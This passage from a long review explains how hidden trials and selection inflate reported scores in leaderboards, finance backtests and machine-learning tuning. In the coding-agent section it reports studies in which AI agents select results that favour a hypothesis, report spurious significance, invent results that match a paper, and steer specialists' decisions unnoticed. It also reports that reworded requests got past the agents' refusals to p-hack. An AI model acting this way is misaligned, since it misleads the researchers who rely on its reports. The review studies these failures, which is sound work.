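A later paper, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), gives a higher estimate for the value of 27 attempts, 32 to 56 points, based on 4,676 Arena matches. It multiplies the expected maximum of 27 draws, about 2.0, by the standard deviation of the scores across different ways of running the evaluation. This spread includes more than random variation in the votes, so the result doesn't contradict the smaller figure from the live test.

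The operators' first defence was that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so companies cannot simply report their highest test score. Willison found this reply disappointing, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. The defence would be good if the public score counted only votes cast after the company chose its model, which would exclude the luck in the earlier votes.

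The paper called on the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, suggesting at most three per company at a time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the operators were reviewing some of the recommendations, such as fairer rules for deciding which models visitors see. Such rules would not stop a company from picking its luckiest variant.

Private testing also gave companies more of the visitors' requests, which they could use for training. When the Cohere team went from one variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, the team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Publishing every score would not remove this advantage, which is closer to contamination than to cherry-picking.

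### Selection without intent

Unlike a company that knowingly chooses among 27 submitted variants, researchers who make a series of reasonable decisions may not realise that they are selecting anything. This is difficult to study in people because they rarely write down the analyses they considered and dropped. It is easier to study in AI coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs. An experimenter can give many copies of the same agent the same data, change one sentence in the instructions and record every step.

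Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked such agents whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in the instructions told some agents that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration views. The rest of the instructions were the same for all agents. They told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

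After the first round, the two groups had nearly the same results. The gap between them grew over the later rounds, and again when the agents chose which model to report. Their final estimates differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the groups' estimates still differed by 0.008, each in the direction of the group's assigned belief.

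In one example from the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs found practically the same small negative effect in a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, and adjusted for them. Either response could be sensible. When reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries of 40 of the agents' analyses, a majority found no major error in 31.

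Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, put the same question to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and got a different answer. Prompting the agents with the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but not their results. For both agents, the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007, very slightly further from the stated belief. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five of 20 runs instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

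The agents then received a much stronger instruction, which was to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that agreed best with the hypothesis. The estimates again changed little. In Claude Code's runs, the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%. But Claude Code now declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, while the number of Codex runs that did so rose only from three to five.

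Under the new instructions, Claude Code mostly stopped using fixed rules to reach a verdict. Only two of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from its written plan, such as requiring at least four of six results to be negative and significant, compared with half under the neutral instructions. The selection happened when Claude Code summarized the estimates, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed it.

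The two experiments disagree about the effect of belief alone, which their designs may partly explain. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, had them review their own results over ten rounds, and recorded the one model each chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared believers with agents that had no stated belief, and averaged over every model the agents ran. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues also saw a gap between the two groups in the models their agents tried before making a final choice. The two experiments also used different language models to run the agents.

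In a larger experiment, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets. Describing the hypothesis to the agent as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. Agents encouraged to hunt for support endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. A stated belief probably matters most when an agent has many chances to look at its results and try again.

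An agent can select results without having a belief. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would come out significant 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. A researcher who ran independent tests and reported any success would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

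The request for something compelling surely encouraged this, but Gunsilius and colleagues point out that Gelman and Loken's forking paths apply to agents too, even when they aren't looking for a favourable result. In one application, they reran agents on many subsamples of real survey data. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis on minimum-wage data.

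Agents sometimes refuse to help with p-hacking, but their refusals depend on how the request is worded. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* notes that Asher and colleagues (2026) found that reframing the request could get past these refusals. The experimenters it describes had some success when they mentioned that the result would be significant without a particular date, then asked whether there were valid reasons for removing it. Someone could ask this sincerely, since there might really have been a fault on that day.

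Even a request to reproduce a published result can steer an agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents with an instruction to favour results close to the original paper's. Codex's accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, but in some cases where agents had previously concluded, correctly, that they could not complete an analysis, they now invented results using numbers from the paper. A researcher acting in good faith could cause the same problem by describing the task in terms of the expected answer.

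An AI agent can also influence the researcher's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible options, and a coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent argued for. The specialists did not know this, and they went along with the agent 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

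## How much of the reported performance disappears on fresh data?

Measuring how much hidden trials add to a reported score requires choosing systems on one set of data and scoring them on another. Researchers in finance and machine learning have done this many times, and the drop on the second set ranged from a tenth of a percentage point to the entire gain.

### Trading strategies after the backtest

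The company Quantopian ran a website where anyone could write and backtest trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, by four Quantopian employees (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratios. Later performance fell further short of the backtest for algorithms that their creators had backtested more often.

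The 2.5% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because six months is a very short test. Over half a year, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing every true ratio exactly would explain only 11% of the variation in the six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence, because the noise in the later results doesn't depend on how many backtests someone had run.

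Academic finance has longer records. Researchers have published hundreds of predictors, also called factors, which are company characteristics such as size or recent price rises that seem to forecast which shares will do better than others. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, checked how 97 predictors from 80 studies performed afterwards. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares it favoured most and selling short the fifth it favoured least (selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls).

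McLean and Pontiff compared portfolio returns over three periods. On average, the original studies covered 27 years of data, the gap between the end of the data and publication was just under five years, and the period after publication was 13 years. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original samples. They estimated that, compared with the original samples, returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after publication.

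The period between the end of a study's sample and its publication is useful for measuring luck, because the researchers had not used those years and few investors had heard of the predictor. McLean and Pontiff call the 26% fall in returns over this period an upper bound on the effect of luck, because some traders read drafts before publication and their trades may have removed part of the profit. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it.

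The 26% figure is uncertain, and other estimates are lower. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by about 10% before publication, which they could not distinguish from zero, and by about 35% after it. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used a statistical model of the publication process to estimate that luck accounted for 12% of the original returns for 156 portfolios. Together, these figures suggest that luck made up roughly a tenth to a quarter of the average published return.

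That is far from the total collapse in the simulations on random prices. Chen and Zimmermann explain that the returns of published predictors vary more than noise could produce. Much of that variation must therefore be real, and when true quality varies a lot, a large share of a winner's lead is real too.

More recently published predictors seem to have held up worse. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published anomalies, found that the fall in the Sharpe ratio grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication. The year alone explains 30% of the differences in this fall between predictors. This could mean that researchers have been overfitting more, or that investors now put more money into each newly published predictor. Measures of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a predictor, also helped to forecast the fall in the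 study.

### Are most published factors false?

Performance could fall by an average of 25% on fresh data because every predictor was modestly exaggerated, or because some predictors are sound and others are worthless. Financial economists have argued for a decade about how many are worthless.

A factor's t-ratio is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-ratio is above 2 or below −2. A worthless factor passes this test about one time in 20, so testing 300 worthless factors would produce about 15 apparent discoveries. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, concluded that a new factor should need a t-ratio above 3. A worthless factor has a t-ratio above 3 or below −3 only about once in 370 tests. They also argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics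 are likely false."

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They began with a study by Hou, Xue and Zhang in which only 35% of factors had a significant return. The share rose to 55.6% with a longer sample, additional factors and different rules for building the portfolios, then to 61.3% when they removed factors that the original papers had never found significant.

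The largest increase came from a change of measure. Hou and colleagues had tested each factor's raw return, whereas Jensen and colleagues tested its alpha, the part of the return that the factor's exposure to the overall market doesn't explain. This raised the share of significant factors by 21 points, to 82.4%. The change has a good justification. Some factors favour shares that move little with the market, and theory predicts a raw return near zero but a positive alpha for them, so a raw return near zero supports the original claim. Still, a choice of measure that changes the result this much can act as a hidden trial. Readers can judge it here because the paper shows the result at every step.

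A standard correction for testing many factors lowered the figure to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues prefer a model that starts by assuming every alpha is zero and then uses evidence from similar factors to estimate each one. This brought the figure back to 82.4%, and it stayed there when they added data from 93 countries. Adjusting the starting assumptions for unpublished failed factors lowered it only slightly, to between 79.8% and 81.5%. They also replied to the complaint that there are too many factors to believe by sorting the 153 in their data into 13 groups. Many of the factors are variations on a single idea, such as comparing a company's price with its profits or assets. Two of the three researchers also work at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may or may not use similar techniques, according to the paper's disclosure.

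Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, tried to settle the matter with a few lines of arithmetic. The goal is the false discovery rate, which is the share of significant findings that are false. By Bayes' rule, it can't be higher than

5% / (share of all tested factors with a t-ratio beyond 2),

because a false factor has a 5% chance of passing. The difficulty is that nobody knows how many factors researchers tested and then left in a drawer. Chen therefore used a worst case, in which a computer builds 29,000 strategies by combining accounting figures without any theory. About 33% of them had t-ratios beyond 2. If researchers with theories succeed at least that often, at most 15% of their significant findings are false (5/33).

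About 38% of worthless strategies should have a t-ratio between −0.5 and 0.5, but only about 21.5% of the 29,000 strategies did. At most 56% of them (21.5/38) can therefore be worthless, which lowers the limit on false findings from 15% to about 9%. Across several studies and methods, most of Chen's limits imply that at least 75% of the findings are true.

Chen argues that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply a similarly low rate of false findings, and that the group reached the opposite conclusion by treating "insignificant" as "false". A factor with a t-ratio of 2.5, for example, fails the hurdle of 3 but may well be real, so counting every such factor as false misclassifies many real ones.

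This is a good reply to the word "false", but Chen's limit has a weakness because it counts tested versions of an idea rather than published papers. A researcher who tries ten independent versions of a worthless idea has a 40% chance that at least one will pass, and can write a paper about it. A real idea may pass in all ten versions, but it usually produces only one paper too. The share of papers based on worthless ideas could therefore be higher than the share of significant versions that are worthless.

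Chen counts a finding as "true" if the factor's real average return was not zero. A true factor can still have returned less than its paper reported, or it can stop working. Chen cites later research in which published strategies were no longer profitable in recent years after trading costs. So the claim that most factors are real is compatible with the 26% fall that McLean and Pontiff found. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone who starts out sceptical should expect some fall. The fall in their data was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they suggest trading or data mining as possible reasons.

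### Strategies from language models

Trading systems built around language models have much shorter histories than these factors. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, cites a re-test of published strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell. The re-test covered two decades and a wider range of investments than the original papers, and the reported advantages shrank substantially. Such a re-test can reveal luck in the choice of period or shares, but it can't separate that luck from a real change, because a strategy might have suited the original period for a good reason.

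Gençay also ran 53 automated searches, in which a language model proposed a strategy, received its backtest results and revised it about a hundred times. In 16 of them, the program reported the best strategy it had found, and it always had one to report. In the other 37, a strategy also had to beat the Sharpe ratio expected from luck, and only one did.

On data held back from the search, the range of plausible Sharpe ratios included zero for every version of the program. There was therefore no convincing sign of profit, though this doesn't prove that the strategies were worthless. The hundred strategies in a search were so similar that they behaved like six to eight independent ones, so a search that looks huge may involve fairly few effective trials.

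### What happens when researchers tune on the test set

Many people tune on the test set, although machine-learning textbooks forbid it. Some popular benchmarks keep their test answers secret, so researchers choose their settings on the public validation questions and report the score on those same questions. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this raises the score.

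The study used five datasets, eight architectures for each dataset and 30 runs for each architecture. Each run drew new training, validation and test sets and trained one model with each of 30 randomly chosen hyperparameter configurations, which included the seed. This made 36,000 models in all. The study then compared the test scores of two models from each run, the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.

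The datasets were CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs; MNIST-1D, a set of artificial signals based on handwritten digits; and three language tasks. In RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another; in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the average accuracy and the number of test items.

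| Dataset | Test items (about) | Standard error (points) | Gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Models that overtook a rival when only they were tuned on the test set | Models that overtook a rival when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.2 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.9 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
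| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 2.1 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The gain in the fourth column compares two models on the same test set, while inflation compares one model's score on the test set with its score on fresh data. Here the gain and the inflation should be equal on average, because the validation and test sets were random halves of the same leftover data. Choosing models on one half should work as well as choosing them on the other, so any advantage the test-tuned model has on the test half must be luck.

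Fregonara and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 using CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs. The models they had picked on the validation set scored 86.16% on average on these photographs, and those picked on the test set scored 86.12%.

On CIFAR-10, both selection methods chose the same model in almost half of the runs, so those runs showed no gain. The best of 30 equally good models with independent errors should score about two standard errors too high, but the average gain was between half and one standard error on all five datasets, because the models shared their test items and some were truly better than others. Tuning on test data also raises scores much less than training on it. Models that Fregonara and colleagues trained on the test items got 99% to 100% of them right, and tuning closed at most a tenth of the gap to that score.

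For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, the gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is mild. The comparison slightly understates the problem, though, because tuning on the test set only raises scores, so the errors don't cancel out across many teams as variation between runs would.

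The last two columns are about rankings. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned a single model on the test set and left its seven rivals with their validation choices, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. When they tuned all eight on the test set, the top model never changed, and the only neighbours to swap places were one pair on MRPC and one on CoLA. Both pairs were so close that their order meant little.

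### The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications

The finding about rankings agrees with older work. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection that researchers had long used to compare image models. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet ones.

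Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop occurred mostly because the new photographs were harder, despite the effort to match the originals. Years of tuning on the same test sets had at first seemed to be the cause. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had learned from everybody else's test scores. Instead, the models ranked in the same order on both tests, and a gain on the old test usually came with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

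Fregonara and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.1, one of Recht's replacement sets, support this. The models they had picked on validation data averaged 93.9% on their own test sets and 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1. The models dropped 7.7 points even though nobody had tuned them on the test items, while tuning on those items added only about 0.12 points. The architectures had a long history on CIFAR-10, so earlier researchers may have favored some that did well there by chance, but the stable order of the models suggests that this effect was small too.

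Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting despite the repeated submissions.

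### When tuning makes the model worse

Schneider and colleagues mainly studied whether the search had ended with the wrong model, rather than whether the winning score was too high. As a search goes on, the best validation score so far can only improve, but a lucky configuration may replace one that was truly better. Performance on fresh data then gets worse, which they call overtuning.

Suppose a model's error on fresh data is 20% with the first configuration and falls to 15% during the search. The search then selects a configuration with a better validation score but a 16% error on fresh data. This loses one of the five percentage points gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final error were 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call anything above 1 severe.

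They calculated this ratio for runs recorded in seven large tuning studies. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had severe overtuning. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved performance on fresh data by even a tenth of a point, because the ratio makes little sense when there is almost no gain to lose. Results varied greatly between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some overtuning and over 15% had severe overtuning.

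Schneider and colleagues systematically varied the conditions of their searches, which tried up to 500 configurations each. Small datasets, a single validation set and flexible models all made overtuning more likely. The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how far the winning configuration's validation score exceeded its score on fresh data. With 500 examples, 100 of them for validation, the estimated gap was about 5 points of accuracy for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and about 3 points for a simple linear method. With 5,000 examples, the gaps were about 2.5 points and half a point.

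### Systems that improve themselves on a few questions

Some language-model systems judge their own progress on far fewer than 100 validation items. The final scores of Hu and Tang's self-rewriting models were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, compared with 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Hu and Tang had written down this comparison before the runs began. Because the questions stayed the same in every round, an early version that scored well by luck could stay in place and keep its inflated score.

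In some cases the whole improvement was luck. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while their accuracy on held-out questions fell by 0.6 points. Hu and Tang found something similar when they gave a newer model an instruction that was already good. On the bank messages, the reported gain was 14.1 points, but there was no real gain. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they require, the reported gain was 12.5 points, but accuracy fell by 2.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains on the two tasks were 3.3 and 5.4 points, and the real gains were 1.8 and 4.3.

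They found the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used tool that rewrites prompts automatically. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2 points. On the bank messages, the score rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers published results on separate test sets, so this doesn't mean their published gains are too high. But anyone who uses the tool's validation score to measure progress may be badly misled.

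GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256, probably because testing a prompt on fewer questions takes less compute, which leaves time to try about ten times as many prompts. A noisy search can therefore find a good prompt but misestimate its performance. That may be acceptable to a user who only wants a working prompt, but not for a researcher who wants to publish the gain.

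### What makes the inflation large

The effects of selection on CIFAR-10 (a tenth of a point) and in a self-improvement loop (20 points) are much closer in size when measured in standard errors. Tuning on the test set added 0.5 to 1.0 standard errors in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues. With 16 questions and an accuracy around 60%, the standard error is about 12 points, so Hu and Tang's 13 to 20 points amount to 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors. McLean and Pontiff's predictors had average returns of about 3.6 standard errors, according to a table in Chen's paper, so a 26% fall is about 0.9 standard errors. These rough conversions suggest that selection adds about one standard error in very different fields.

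The amount of data then matters most, because it determines the size of the standard error. The CIFAR-10 test sets had about 22 times as many items as the RTE test sets. This and the higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 make the standard error nine times smaller than on RTE. The average gain from tuning on the test set was about 15 times smaller.

The share of a reported gain that remains on fresh data depends on how large the real improvement is relative to the noise. If the real improvement is three standard errors and selection adds one, a quarter of the reported gain will disappear. If the real improvement is a tenth of a standard error, as it was for GEPA on the bank messages, nearly all of the gain will disappear. Searching for small improvements to a good system is therefore riskier than searching for the first system that works at all.

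Luck inflates the winner's score more when the search is longer or cleverer. Fregonara and colleagues chose 30 configurations at random, and they warn that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. Schneider and colleagues cite a comparison that found this for Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to decide what to try next. Its winners had more inflated validation scores than those of a random search but did slightly better on fresh data, so the extra inflation is not necessarily a reason to avoid the method.

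Unequal tuning can do the most harm when the inflation is small. A gain of one or two points on RTE hardly changes anyone's opinion of a model, but it moved five of the eight models past a competitor.

### Do stable rankings excuse inflated scores?

Fregonara and colleagues think researchers can reasonably compare published models that were tuned on the test set with one another, as long as everybody discloses the tuning. They don't want the practice to become normal. If all the scores are too high by about the same amount, the best model still ranks first. This is a fair argument for someone who only wants to pick a model from a list.

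The rankings in their experiment were averaged over 30 runs, but a typical paper has only one. Within a single RTE run, tuning all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set changed the order of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models on average. Rerunning the experiment on newly drawn data changed about five. So tuning every model on the test set changed the ranking less than chance did, but a ranking from a single run was not very reliable to begin with.

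The inflation also differed slightly between models. On RTE, it added 2.8 points to the weakest model's score and 1.3 to the strongest's, which made the gap between them look smaller than it was. A paper can therefore get the size of an improvement wrong even when it ranks the models correctly.

Many claims depend on a model's actual score rather than its rank. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will miss a tumour needs the actual error rate. Claiming that a model beats human experts means comparing its score with a human score that tuning has not inflated. A trading strategy has to earn more than zero, and the best of many worthless strategies makes no money even though it ranks first.

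The argument also holds only if everyone tuned equally hard, which outsiders usually can't check. On Chatbot Arena, some companies tried many private variants while others submitted one. Fregonara and colleagues cite an audit by Koleiev and colleagues (2026) of public leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs. The auditors deliberately tuned one model on the test set, and it reached the top ranks.

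## How can a result be corrected when the trials are known?

If a team discloses every configuration it tried, readers can estimate how much of the best score is luck. The simplest corrections need only the number of trials, while others also need each trial's score or its return on every day of the backtest. Most of these methods come from finance, but several also work for machine-learning scores.

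### Adjusting the p-values

The oldest corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would, by luck, look at least as good as the one tested. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, a threshold suited to a single test.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. If a researcher tried ten strategies and the best has a p-value of 0.05, the corrected value is 0.5, which is very weak evidence. Accepting only results with corrected values of 0.05 or less keeps the probability of even one false discovery at or below 5%, however strongly the tests are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the previous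 one to match it.

A more lenient approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the significant ones. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) uses a method by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY), which also allows for any correlation between the tests. For six tests, the paper's version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, leaves the largest unchanged, and multiplies each of the others by 6 × 2.45 / i, where i is its place in the list and 2.45 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6. Then, working down from the largest, it lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the next one in the list to match it.

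Harvey and Liu apply all three methods to the same six strategies:

| Strategy | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 4 | 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 5 | 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Significant at 5% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

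Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for investors. They argue that ruling out every false discovery makes sense for a space mission, where one faulty part can be catastrophic, but that an asset manager can accept a few bad strategies among many good ones.

Their argument is weaker when a researcher reports only one winner. BHY is lenient here because four strategies have similarly small p-values, which suggests that some of them are real. For strategy 1 on its own, BHY is stricter than Bonferroni.

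### The haircut Sharpe ratio

Investors often halve a backtested Sharpe ratio as a rule of thumb. Harvey and Liu instead calculate the cut, which they call a haircut, from the number of tests.

Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years and is the best of 200 independent attempts. Multiplying 0.75 by the square root of 20 gives a t-ratio of 3.35, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0008. The probability that at least one of 200 worthless strategies would do this well is

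1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15.

In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a t-ratio of about 1.45. Dividing by the square root of 20 converts this back to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of 57%. A Sharpe ratio of 0.32 from a single test would be as convincing as the original result was after all the trials. The adjusted ratio is not a forecast of future performance.

This calculation assumes independent tests. For correlated tests, Harvey and Liu use Holm or BHY, but these methods need the p-values of the other trials, which outsiders rarely have. Harvey and Liu therefore simulate the missing trials with a statistical model based on more than 300 published factors. They adjust the new strategy's p-value together with the simulated ones, repeat this many times and take the median. The haircut then depends on how well the model describes unpublished strategies.

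They also used the simple formula for independent tests to calculate haircuts for three well-known ways of choosing shares. The years of data for the third strategy in this table are calculated from its Sharpe ratio and t-ratio.

| Strategy | Years of data | Sharpe ratio | t-ratio | Haircut for 10 tests | For 50 tests | For 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that are cheap relative to profits | 49.5 | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
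| Shares that have recently risen | 49.5 | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Shares that move little with the market | about 87 | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Harvey and Liu conclude that a flat 50% haircut is too harsh for high Sharpe ratios and too lenient for low ones. They are right, but the table exaggerates the effect of the Sharpe ratio because the best strategy also has the longest record. With 49.5 years of data instead of 87, its haircut for 50 tests would be about 13% instead of 8%.

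The same method can set a minimum return. A strategy with 20 years of monthly data and a standard deviation of 10% a year needs an average return of at least 4.4% a year to be significant in a single test. If researchers have run 300 tests, BHY raises the minimum to 7.4%.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The haircut calculation ignores the shape of the return distribution, which is rarely a bell curve. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) corrects for both this shape and the number of trials.

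The shape of the return distribution matters because two strategies can have the same Sharpe ratio but very different risks of a sudden large loss. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns followed a bell curve, the confidence that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be 98%. But its skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, which raises the standard error by about half and lowers the confidence to 91%. A third year with the same statistics would raise the confidence to 95%.

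The deflated Sharpe ratio replaces zero in this calculation with the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N worthless trials should reach:

SR₀ = √V · M

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness · SR + ¼ · (kurtosis − 1) · SR²) ]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio, V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, M is the expected maximum of N draws, from the approximation given earlier, and T is the number of returns. Z[x] is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. If the returns are daily, all Sharpe ratios in the formula must be daily too. Dividing a yearly ratio by the square root of the number of trading days in a year gives the daily ratio.

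*New financial analysis tools at CARMA* (Salehipour, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) describes a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, or five years. The strategy is the best of 100 independent trials whose yearly Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

For 100 trials M is 2.53, so the threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year. Dividing the annual Sharpe ratios by √250 gives daily values of 0.158 for the strategy and 0.113 for the threshold. The difference of 0.045, multiplied by √1,249, is 1.59. The expression under the second square root is 1 + 3 × 0.158 + 2.25 × 0.158² = 1.53, and its root is 1.24. Dividing 1.59 by 1.24 gives 1.28, and Z[1.28] is 0.90. This is below the usual cutoff of 0.95, so the strategy fails despite its high Sharpe ratio.

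The result depends heavily on the number of trials. Keeping everything else the same gives these values:

| Trials | Threshold (yearly Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.73 | 0.34 |

The strategy passes with up to 46 trials. If its returns were normally distributed, it would pass with up to 88.

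The formula's result of 0.90 is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.79 would have shown less than 2.5. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), which provides code for the formula, incorrectly describes 0.90 as the chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is positive, a common misreading of a significance test. That chance also depends on how many good strategies there were among the candidates, which the formula doesn't include.

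The variance of Sharpe ratios across trials matters as much as the number of trials. With five years of data, luck alone should give worthless strategies a variance of about 0.2, not the 0.5 used in the example. Using 0.2 lowers the threshold to 1.13 and raises the deflated Sharpe ratio to 0.99, so the strategy passes easily.

The strategy would also pass under Harvey and Liu's method. Its t-ratio is 5.6, and multiplying its p-value by 100 gives a haircut of only about 15%, which leaves a Sharpe ratio of 2.1. The two methods disagree mainly because the deflated Sharpe ratio treats all the variation between trials as luck. That makes it too strict if some of the variation comes from real differences in quality, but if the variation comes from noise that the standard formula misses, the haircut is too small. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) uses the theoretical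 variance of a Sharpe ratio as its benchmark for luck.

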